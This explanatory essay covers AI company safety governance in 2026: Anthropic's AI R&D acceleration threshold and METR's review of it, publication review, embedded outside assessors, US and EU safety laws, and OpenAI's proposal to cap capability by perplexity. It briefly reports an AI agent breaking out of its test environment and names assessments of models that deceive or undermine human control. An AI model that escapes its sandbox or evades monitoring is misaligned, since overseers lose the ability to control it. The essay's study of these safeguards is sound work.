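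That interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of it. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff had not expected a large acceleration. This makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

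Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued the next day that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. She also worked out how much faster the researchers themselves must be going:

- Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training. For AI's help with research to double overall progress, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before.
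- Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of two to three requires four to nine times the labour.
- The easy discoveries go first, so the figure must rise over time. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. Cotra's estimate depends on a very simple model, but the direction of the argument is sound. By the time overall progress has doubled in speed, AI will probably have been transforming the researchers' work for months, which matters to anyone drafting a threshold. Anthropic's policy lets the company add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure, and a governance researcher there could usefully propose one.

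At the start of November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where the company expects its research to go. METR's findings may have hastened the 10 November announcement, but Anthropic did not give them as its reason.

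### What Anthropic then had to do

Meeting the threshold did not in itself oblige Anthropic to pause training or hold back a model. The policy lists what the company plans to do at that point:

- complete ambitious research projects on security;
- keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems;
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, including by examining their inner workings;
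- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- publish Risk Reports on all of this, with at least one outside reviewer.

Some of this was already under way, including the security projects, which Anthropic had launched by April. Much of the list comes from the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals the policy describes as "not hard commitments".

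Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it is about to have a model that meets the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. That would be hard to show, since Christiano notes that OpenAI has predicted it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a convincing case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then match their protections before continuing. Christiano's view that the industry is not on track suggests that this condition doesn't hold either.

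The wording of the November statement may also have postponed one duty. Anthropic must get a full outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold. It had said that its expectations crossed the threshold but its newest released model did not. A strict reader could conclude that the duty begins only when Anthropic names a model that does, although Anthropic promises an outside reviewer anyway in its plan for the threshold. The next Risk Report is due by February 2027.

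Under the 2025 policy, the same finding could have stopped a release. Dramatic acceleration was then a threshold that required its own safeguards, and Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate ones. In 2026, the main effect of crossing the threshold was that investors and governments learned that a leading company expected AI to double the speed of its progress. They could then decide whether to act.

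### How the process fails

A company can ask for advice after it has made up its mind, and the easiest way to detect this is to compare dates. METR's review appeared on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date of the models it discussed, so its view that they might have crossed the threshold came too late to affect their early use. In May, METR published its criticism of the February report, warning, among other things, that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research at an earlier stage.

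Anthropic's procedure makes such delays likely. Outside reviewers receive a Risk Report within a week of the board and the Trust, after the executives have approved it, and Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days. It says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report. Finishing them before the executives decide would be even better. A governance team can keep its own log of when someone asked for advice, when the team gave it and when the company actually made the decision.

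Another failure is to revise a threshold just as a model approaches it. In May 2025, Anthropic dropped sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its next level of security had to withstand, and eight days later it announced that it was applying that level to a new model. It argued that insiders mattered little to the threats that level addressed, because people seeking help with weapons were more likely to trick a model than to steal it. On 10 February 2026, it said it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for AI research, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

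People study a threshold's wording most carefully when the threshold is close, so that is when they are most likely to find good reasons to change it. The July 2026 rewording made the acceleration threshold harder to meet in one respect, yet Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later. Suspicion is still reasonable when a company rewrites a threshold that applies to itself. A company could address that suspicion by publishing its results under both the old and the new wording for at least one reporting period.

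A framework can also lack an owner. This shows when nobody can say who decides whether a test was good enough, or when several people each name someone else. OpenAI's reorganisation of its Preparedness work in the summer of 2026 raised this worry because it put separate leaders in charge of separate risks. Anthropic has a named owner, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who proposes changes to the policy, interprets it and approves decisions under it. That puts a lot of trust in one person, so staff can report a breach to an executive outside the officer's control, and a complaint about the officer also goes to a member of the board.

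An owner should at least catch small breaches before they become habits. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run other tests without some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal, began tracking the gaps in its testing, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

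## Publishing from inside a company and keeping independence

Executives can read a researcher's memo on the day it is finished, but people outside the company can read the findings only after colleagues from other departments approve the text in a publication review. OpenAI does not name the reviewers in its advert for the Strategic Futures programme manager, who would coordinate this process. But the manager would also work with Legal, Communications, Research and Global Affairs, which all have reasons to want to read the text before publication.

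Posts on the team's blog give their authors' own views, but if they go through the same process, someone at OpenAI has still approved the wording.

Reviewers usually object to a sentence because it could help a rival, an attacker or an opponent in a lawsuit, or embarrass the company. In this invented example, a researcher has drafted a paper on how businesses use the company's newest model.

| Sentence in the draft | Who objects | Reason | What the author could offer |
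|---|---|---|---|
| "A new way of choosing data cut the cost of training by 40%." | Research | A rival could copy the method | Write that training became cheaper, and give the details to an outside assessor |
| "Testers beat the safeguard in 12 of 200 attempts by switching languages mid-request." | Security | Attackers could repeat the trick | Publish the rate now and the trick after engineers have fixed it |
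| "Nine customers screened job applicants with the model, which may be illegal." | Legal | An opposing lawyer could quote it | Keep the number and drop the legal opinion |
| "Firms that adopted the model hired 8% fewer junior staff." | Communications | Bad headlines | Nothing, because this is the paper's main finding |

An author can usually meet the first three objections by giving less detail, but cutting the hiring figure would leave no paper. Few reviewers will admit to finding a result embarrassing. They may say instead that the sample is small or the paper needs more context, and sometimes they will be right. The author can ask whether the reviewers would have the same doubts about the sample if it showed firms hiring 8% more.

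Review also tends to get stricter as a company becomes better known, because a reviewer who approves a damaging sentence may be blamed, while hardly anyone notices when a good paper goes unpublished. Brundage helped write several versions of OpenAI's review policy and thought some limits were reasonable. By 2024 the company was so prominent, and so many people checked its publications from different angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the subjects he cared about.

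A paper can cause trouble by embarrassing the company, even if it reveals no secrets. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "laid into" Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Obsolete's *End of an Era*, which calls the paper obscure, says Altman reportedly tried to get her off the board over it. Toner sat on the board that could dismiss Altman, and a junior researcher without that power might well choose a safer subject after hearing the story.

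### Telling research from advocacy

Readers can't see what a review removed, but they can look for published results that the company would probably have preferred to leave out. When Favaro and Clark tested research judgement at Anthropic, they published both the 64% figure, which an advocate would have reported alone, and the unflattering 20% figure.

A regular series of results is better evidence of independence than one unflattering result, because a company could publish one and hold back ten. Anthropic has promised a monthly survey of how people see AI affecting their jobs, and if a month were missing, readers could ask why. Researchers can get the same protection for a single study by announcing its question and method before they have any results.

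Readers can also judge a team's independence by comparing its recommendations with what the company lobbies for. The two may match because the company's policy staff followed the research, so a match alone is weak evidence that the research is advocacy. A team that has published for years without recommending anything its employer opposed deserves more suspicion.

A text can give readers the wrong impression even when every sentence in it is true. One example is Anthropic's August 2026 statement that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic gave its central estimate only in the private version, so few readers would have known to ask about it.

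### Ball's terms and Brundage's departure

Dean Ball joined OpenAI on the condition that he could keep writing for himself. He told readers of Hyperdimensional that nobody at the company approves or edits his newsletter, his posts on X or the book he is due to publish in 2027. He is free to disagree publicly with OpenAI and its leaders, and he said he could not have taken the job otherwise.

He also listed exceptions. The law may prevent him from discussing a lawsuit involving OpenAI, particularly if he knows non-public facts about it, and similar limits apply to future products and "other confidential company plans". The last exception is broad for someone who works on a company's internal rules, because a plan to weaken a release rule would probably be confidential while public criticism could still change it.

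The arrangement covers Ball's personal writing, but his team's publications still need internal approval. He had more bargaining power than most applicants because he brought a readership and a book contract. He also told readers that he did not expect any stark disagreement with OpenAI, which made it easier for the company to grant him that freedom. A new PhD with no audience would find it harder to get the same terms.

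Brundage gave three reasons for leaving OpenAI in 2024. First, the limits on publishing had become too much for him, and the job left no time for research that he thought would have more effect from outside the industry. Second, he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. Third, he wanted to be less biased. He wrote that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day, and that he was sure some bias had affected his own analysis.

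Brundage also expected to be more persuasive outside the company. When someone at an AI company warns that AI is advancing quickly, people often dismiss the warning as hype. He accepted that he would lose some information about the newest systems, but in 2024 he saw no large gap between what the companies had and what the public could use. That claim is harder to make in 2026, when outside assessors have to negotiate for access to models that OpenAI uses only internally.

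Obsolete infers that OpenAI was policing Brundage's papers too harshly. His own account was milder. He told colleagues that people nearly always overestimate how bad the consequences of raising concerns will be, and OpenAI had offered to support his independent work.

### OpenAI's economists

A more serious complaint came from OpenAI's economic research team in late 2025. Four anonymous sources told WIRED that the company had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative effects, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from the team, according to beSpacific. Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, had concluded that it was difficult to publish high-quality research there. He now works at METR, Gizmodo reports.

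Several outlets repeated the story, but all of them relied on WIRED, so it is less well supported than it seems. Cunningham declined to comment. WIRED wrote that he had left OpenAI "entirely", so the other person may only have changed teams.

OpenAI replied by pointing to the team's wider scope and its hiring of a chief economist, according to Briefly's summary of WIRED's story. Neither answers the complaint, which was about what the company would publish rather than how much it studied. The chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, had been in the job since at least October 2024, almost a year before Cunningham left. OpenAI could settle much of the matter by saying how many economics papers its reviewers had stopped and why.

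### How outside assessors publish

Independent assessors can tell readers when the company has removed something, a right that neither Ball nor Brundage mentioned having. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

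METR's November assessment of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research had looser terms, which let Anthropic redact "any non-public information". The work had begun on 12 August, two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

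Greater access can leave an assessor with more evidence that it isn't allowed to publish. For an earlier review, METR worked from a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a version of Anthropic's risk report containing five passages omitted from the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. By November, METR had spent eleven weeks at the company, and readers had to take much of its reasoning on trust.

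They therefore need to know how independent METR is. METR took no payment from Anthropic, as Bot Mutiny notes, but it did get free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR as an auditor and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR.

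Seven weeks after Gyges wrote this, METR said that Anthropic's models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had publicly said they had not reached. Friendship evidently did not stop METR from saying so. The objection about authority still holds, because METR can study only what Anthropic continues to show it.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likens this arrangement to contract work.

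The other two published their terms in more detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a check on the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
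|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What the company may ask to remove | Material in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor may say about it | Whether the redaction was justified | How it affects the conclusions | Whether it meaningfully affected the conclusions |
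| Further limits | None announced beyond the categories | Nothing learned from talking to staff, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce's last restriction is the most serious in the table because it keeps both the evidence and the conclusion from the public, while a redaction may remove only the evidence. Transluce will study at least one internal-only model, and its findings about that model will go to OpenAI and to the Safety and Security Committee, which receives the full report. Transluce can still publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

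In September, Altman had promised assessors "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its access does not compare with an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that OpenAI had not kept the promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), so an employee with a complaint about a manager would find it hard to approach Apollo discreetly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

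OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors, published in September, include time to fix a problem before the public hears of it. Software security researchers have a similar custom and often allow 90 days. But an AI company may release a new model in that time, and it could then describe the finding as out of date.

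### Whether to work inside at all

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI by early October. Digital Market Reports quoted him as calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

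Bengio also doubts that good people inside these companies can do much. At a 2026 summit in Copenhagen, he said that competition is so fierce that even well-meaning leaders must copy their rivals or disappear, according to CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*. He proposed democratic rules that bind every company. If he is right, an adviser could completely persuade the chief executive and still not change what the company does.

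Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent in September despite thinking that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track. He argued that a developer acting alone can slow down where necessary, share evidence about its risks and help to build common standards. If OpenAI rises to the occasion, he wrote, "we could significantly reduce risk". But Christiano sits on a committee that can halt a release, so his reasons apply only in part to somebody considering a research job. Ball's reason applies more directly. He found that his ideas about how companies should govern themselves would stay "hopelessly abstract" until he could see one from within.

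Christiano and Coxon agree that the danger is severe, so greater certainty about the risk might not resolve their disagreement. They seem to differ more on whether a company can be careful while its rivals are not, and evidence could help with that question. Anthropic dropped its general promise to stop if safeguards fell short, citing its competitors, which supports Bengio. A company that delayed a profitable model on its own researchers' advice, with no law or rival forcing it to, would support Christiano. Such delays may have happened, but outsiders would rarely hear of them unless the company published the advice and the date of its decision.

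People also disagree about who takes over when a careful person leaves. Those who stay often assume the replacement would care less, while those who leave may think the job made little difference anyway. Former colleagues could check what happened to each person's projects a year after they left. A good place to start would be Brundage's work advising OpenAI's executives and board, for which he named no successor.

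Obsolete points out that a public resignation puts pressure on the company and may make regulation more likely, but also discourages other careful people from applying. Losing these applicants could matter a great deal if the company's leaders might have listened to them, but hardly matters if the leaders never would have.

Bias from working at a company can be tested. Employees and outsiders could forecast the same events, such as the date a model crosses a threshold, and a third party could score the forecasts. Comparing what people wrote before and after they joined the company would also help, though people sometimes change their minds for good reasons.

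No study can determine whether it is right to take a salary from an AI company in order to reduce the risk that its product kills a great many people. Two people could accept Christiano's estimate of a 15% risk of losing control of AI over three years and still make opposite choices.

For governance researchers in particular, Brundage's position is the most convincing. He thought that policy research, more often than safety or security work, was better done outside companies, but that a company still needs some people pushing it towards good policies. Legislators are less likely to pass a proposed law if they distrust its author's employer, whereas a safeguard works whether or not the public trusts the engineer who built it. A researcher who mainly wants to change a company's release rules therefore has a good reason to join it, but one who mainly wants to write legislation should probably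 work elsewhere.

### Terms to settle before joining

A candidate has the most bargaining power between receiving an offer and signing it, and should get the answers to these questions in writing.

- On what grounds may the company refuse or change a paper? Apollo's agreement offers useful wording, since OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- How long can a review take? Without a deadline, a reviewer can stop a paper by never replying. After perhaps 20 working days, the decision should pass to a named executive.
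- May the author tell readers that the company removed something, and how this affects the conclusions? METR, Apollo and Transluce all obtained some version of this right, so an employee can reasonably ask for it.
- Which personal writing needs no approval? Someone copying Ball's terms should ask what counts as a confidential plan, and whether criticism of a policy the company has already published is always allowed.
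- Who hears an appeal? Transluce can take a dispute over redactions to the Safety and Security Committee. An employee needs somebody outside their own chain of managers.
- What must the researcher sign on leaving, and can they finish their research elsewhere?

Candidates tend to overlook the last question, though it can cost them the most money. From at least 2019 until 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned, which was often most of their pay. The public learned of this only because one departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and told a journalist at Vox. OpenAI then dropped the requirement. A candidate should still ask to see the current exit papers and to speak to a researcher whose paper the company has turned down.

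## Taking recommendations to governments

Governance researchers at AI companies can bring their ideas to governments by writing papers with academics, answering official consultations, publishing policy blueprints, paying outsiders to do research, and sometimes taking government jobs themselves. A company can also make a voluntary promise that legislators later turn into law, and this route has left the fullest public record.

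### Joint papers and consultations

A paper with academic co-authors tends to carry more weight with officials than one from a company alone, since some of its authors have no commercial interest in the subject. Shevlane and colleagues' May 2023 paper on testing models for extreme risks had authors from three AI companies and several universities. Anthropic published a safety framework based on such tests that September, and by May 2024, 16 companies had promised governments that they would publish one. That is very quick for academic work, although others were calling for similar tests at the time. But 21 authors have to agree on every sentence, which encourages phrases like "sufficiently concerning" that are too vague for a law.

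A response to a consultation can change the wording of a rule. The EU, for example, consulted on its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. Independent experts published a first draft in November 2024, and nearly 1,000 participants, including the companies, could comment on successive drafts before the final version appeared in July 2025. Responses are usually due within weeks, so a team can contribute only research it has already done. Officials may discount a company's response because they know it has probably passed through the company's lawyers and lobbyists. A researcher can help by proposing replacement wording for a specific clause and attaching the evidence, so that officials can judge the change without trusting the company.

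### Moving between companies and government

The fastest way to get an idea into government can be to take a job there. Jade Leung, for example, led governance work at OpenAI before she became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models for the government.

People also move from policy work to AI companies. Dean Ball was a senior adviser at the White House and a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan before he joined OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump’s AI-policy architect* (2026). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was one of three leaders of the expert group whose report shaped California's AI safety law, and Anthropic later announced that he would become its first Chief Global Affairs Officer.

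Such moves raise concerns about regulatory capture, in which policy serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. An official who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to treat it gently, and one who has just left a company may see its problems the way its executives do. None of this shows that Leung, Ball or Cuéllar did anything improper. The Next Web notes that Ball often criticises both AI companies and government.

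A researcher who moves into government may have to sell equity or stay out of decisions about their former employer. Those decisions could be a large part of an AI specialist's job.

### From company frameworks to statutes

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks by May 2024. That month, the British and South Korean governments held a summit in Seoul and persuaded many more companies to promise to publish one. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports 16 signatories, from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe. According to *New voluntary commitments*, the companies would show how they had kept their promises "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France.

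They also agreed to state what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if their safeguards could not keep its risks below that level, as the law firm Freshfields explains. More organisations had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). But nobody could penalise a company that failed to keep its commitments. In 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a framework, fewer than had signed.

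Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's July 2025 code send their full framework to the EU's AI Office. They publish only "a summarised version", and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They also agree to go ahead with a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but a company can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding.

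California took longer to agree on a law. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits of the most capable models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their final report, in June 2025, emphasised transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, worked the findings into a new bill, SB 53, in July. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

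SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters. Legislators added several things that the Seoul signatories had not promised. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state and share their assessments of catastrophic risk, employees who report dangers get legal protection, and the state can fine companies that break the rules. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) still calls SB 1047 stricter than SB 53. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits, according to the legislation tracker LegiPlex, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

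New York's RAISE Act was weakened more before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to "conspicuously publish" a safety protocol and banned them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's. They dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept a faster deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days, and added an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator.

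| Text | Duty to publish | Must a company hold back a dangerous model? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" | Yes, above its own threshold | Nobody |
| EU code, July 2025 | "a summarised version" of the framework, where necessary | Yes, unless it judges the risks acceptable | EU AI Office, under the AI Act |
| SB 53, September 2025 | "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" | No general duty | California's attorney general |
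| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | "conspicuously publish" a safety protocol | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | New York's attorney general |
| RAISE Act as amended | Similar to California's | No general duty | New York's attorney general, with the new office |

The American states therefore require companies to publish their promises, but don't require them to promise to stop. A company in California must follow its own framework, but it can change that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its general promise to stop, which California could otherwise have enforced. Researchers who draft a safety framework are now writing part of their company's legal obligations, and should expect its lawyers to examine the wording much more closely than they did in 2023.

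The idea took a little over two years to get from Anthropic's first framework to a law in force. That is fast for legislation but slow compared with the pace of AI development. This route also favours rules that companies have already accepted. Legislators can argue that publishing a framework is practical because several companies have done it, which they cannot do for a measure that no company has tried.

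Advocacy groups also pushed for these laws. The California Legislature lists three as sponsors of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. In *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, Curi (2026) reports that OpenAI "successfully influenced" both the California and New York laws. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, calls the strategy "reverse federalism", in which several large states pass similar rules that become a national standard in practice while Congress is stuck.

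### OpenAI's policy blueprints

Publishing a blueprint is the quickest way for a company to put a complete set of proposals in front of officials, because it can do so at any time. OpenAI released two documents on 3 June 2026. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar measure in Illinois, SB 315. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a national framework built on those state measures. It also proposes strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, and preparing the rest of government for threats to national security and public safety.

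In some ways OpenAI is asking for more than the states have required. It wants Congress to make CAISI evaluate the most capable models, set up a system of independent assessors, and give priority to monitoring progress towards recursive self-improvement. California had dropped compulsory audits nine months earlier.

In return, OpenAI wants federal law to preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject, but only once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. A company can reasonably object to following fifty different sets of rules. But the states have been quicker than Congress to pass AI safety laws, and preemption would stop them from fixing a weak federal one. What states could still do would depend largely on how Congress words the law. OpenAI wants to override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", and a legislator should ask whether California could still bring back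 its annual audit.

OpenAI's record makes some readers suspicious of its blueprints. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* compares an earlier set of OpenAI's proposals with SB 1047, which the company lobbied Newsom to veto. Both included audits, incident reporting and wider access to AI. The article considers the charitable explanation that OpenAI objected mainly to a state making such rules. OpenAI's support for three state measures in 2026 makes this explanation harder to believe, unless the company now sees state laws as a step towards a federal one, which is roughly how it describes them.

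A company risks little by proposing a law that no legislator has introduced as a bill. Officials can learn more from what the company does when legislators have to vote, so a researcher who helps write a policy blueprint could ask the public policy team to commit in advance to supporting a bill that contains the blueprint's main points. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI accepts a responsibility to be clear about its positions and how it advocates for them, so such a request would fit its policy.

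### A limit on how capable AI may become

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a much more ambitious proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the proposal's two principles. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of its test environment in September, and that it lost ground to competitors as a result. It wants shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind.

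They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, an idea that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the week before. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) connects the timing to two events that had unsettled the industry: a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a report that AI was speeding up AI research.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage one word at a time (strictly, one fragment of a word) and notes the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then:

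perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N]

The part in square brackets is called the loss. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity for new models. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

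Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool, published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

Loss misses much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems and write code, which can make it far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

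| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan also warned that companies might rely more on reinforcement learning, which a limit on loss would not restrict. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this kind of training has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the wait to find better ways to train, and then move very quickly once the limit loosened.

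Outside critics add that a company could game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but it gives some correct words a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it would comply with any limit. An auditor would notice that at once, but a smaller change could be harder to spot. If a company trained the model with a perplexity of 4 to give one word in every hundred a probability of one in a million, its perplexity would rise to about 4.5 and it would be hardly less useful.

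Larsen and colleagues still support the idea. They think that it would slow development while companies work out something better, that a third party could easily write a shared test, and that auditors would probably catch the worst cheating. They would also like the limit to cover improvements in training methods.

Kaplan's figures are a convincing argument against using perplexity alone. But Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and had listed progress outside pretraining among the difficulties, so the two companies disagree less than their exchange suggests. According to Faisal, Kaplan would combine a capability score for the finished model with tests of whether it can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside each company would check the numbers. This would cover more of the danger, but the companies would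 have to negotiate three measures instead of one.

Neither side has settled the political questions. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check that companies keep to it, or say what would happen to a company that broke it.

### Paying outsiders to do the research

Anthropic announced a $200 million Economic Futures Research Fund on 10 June 2026, together with its economic proposals. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026), those proposals set out what the US government could do if unemployment reached 5%, 10% or an "unprecedented" level. The fund is supposed to pay for research into which of the policies work.

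Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) followed in July. It has five priorities:

- how employers bring AI into the workplace, and what this does to their staff;
- retraining and other help for people changing jobs;
- income support for people who lose work to AI;
- ways to give workers a share of the gains, such as investment accounts or dividends;
- public spending, including on guaranteed jobs.

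Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, and none will be below $1 million, so the money would pay for roughly seven to 40 projects. Only institutions can apply. Anthropic says it found many small grants hard to manage, and some of these questions do need large trials. But a young economist with an awkward idea and no research centre will need to find another funder.

Anthropic chose the priorities and took many of them from its own policy proposals. The agenda names no outside panel to select the projects. The list includes research on taxing computing power and automation, and such taxes could cost Anthropic a great deal, so it isn't just a list of things that would help the company. Anthropic's influence is more likely to show in what the list leaves out. All five priorities concern how workers, employers and governments can adapt to AI, and none covers whether a slower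 rollout would do less harm. Anthropic welcomes proposals outside its priorities, so an economist could find out how open the fund is by applying to study that question.

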